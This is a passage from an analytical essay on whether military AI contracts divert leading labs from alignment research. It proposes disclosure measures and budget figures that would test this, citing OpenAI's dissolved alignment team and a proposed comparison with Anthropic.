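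Some disclosure is still possible. EdgeRunner keeps most of its military test questions private, but it lets any member of the US armed forces or civil servant request an audit, and it has made one set of 1,047 questions available. The Pentagon could similarly publish the number and kind of serious failures for each type of system without revealing any operation. The blog post on *Embedded Judgment* predicts that many militaries will insist on auditing the post-training of the versions they buy, in which case at least someone outside the lab would have checked it.

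### Figures that would settle the question

Better evidence would come from the labs' own budgets. The most useful figures would be the researcher hours and computing power that each lab devotes to alignment research every quarter, counted separately from work on filters and usage policies. It would also help to have the same figures for the military versions alone, and to know how long each lab tests a model between the end of training and release, and how many alignment researchers leave or move to defence projects.

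No leading lab appears to publish any of this regularly. OpenAI came close in July 2023, when it promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. It dissolved the team in May 2024 and never published how much of that computing power the team had received. This was more than a year before OpenAI's $200 million Pentagon contract, so a lab can pull back from an alignment commitment without much military money being involved.

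Anthropic's exclusion makes it possible to test whether defence demand draws researchers away from alignment. If it does, Anthropic should have put relatively more effort into alignment after March 2026 than OpenAI and Google did. Comparing alignment work before and after the July 2025 contracts would prove little by itself, because four leading labs received them within weeks of each other. The comparison with Anthropic would need to measure hours of alignment work as well as its share of all work. Anthropic's sales grew about twelvefold in a year, so its alignment team could have grown quickly and still become a smaller part of the company. The outside auditors that six companies have agreed to hire could collect these figures in confidence, if the standards due in January 2027 require it.
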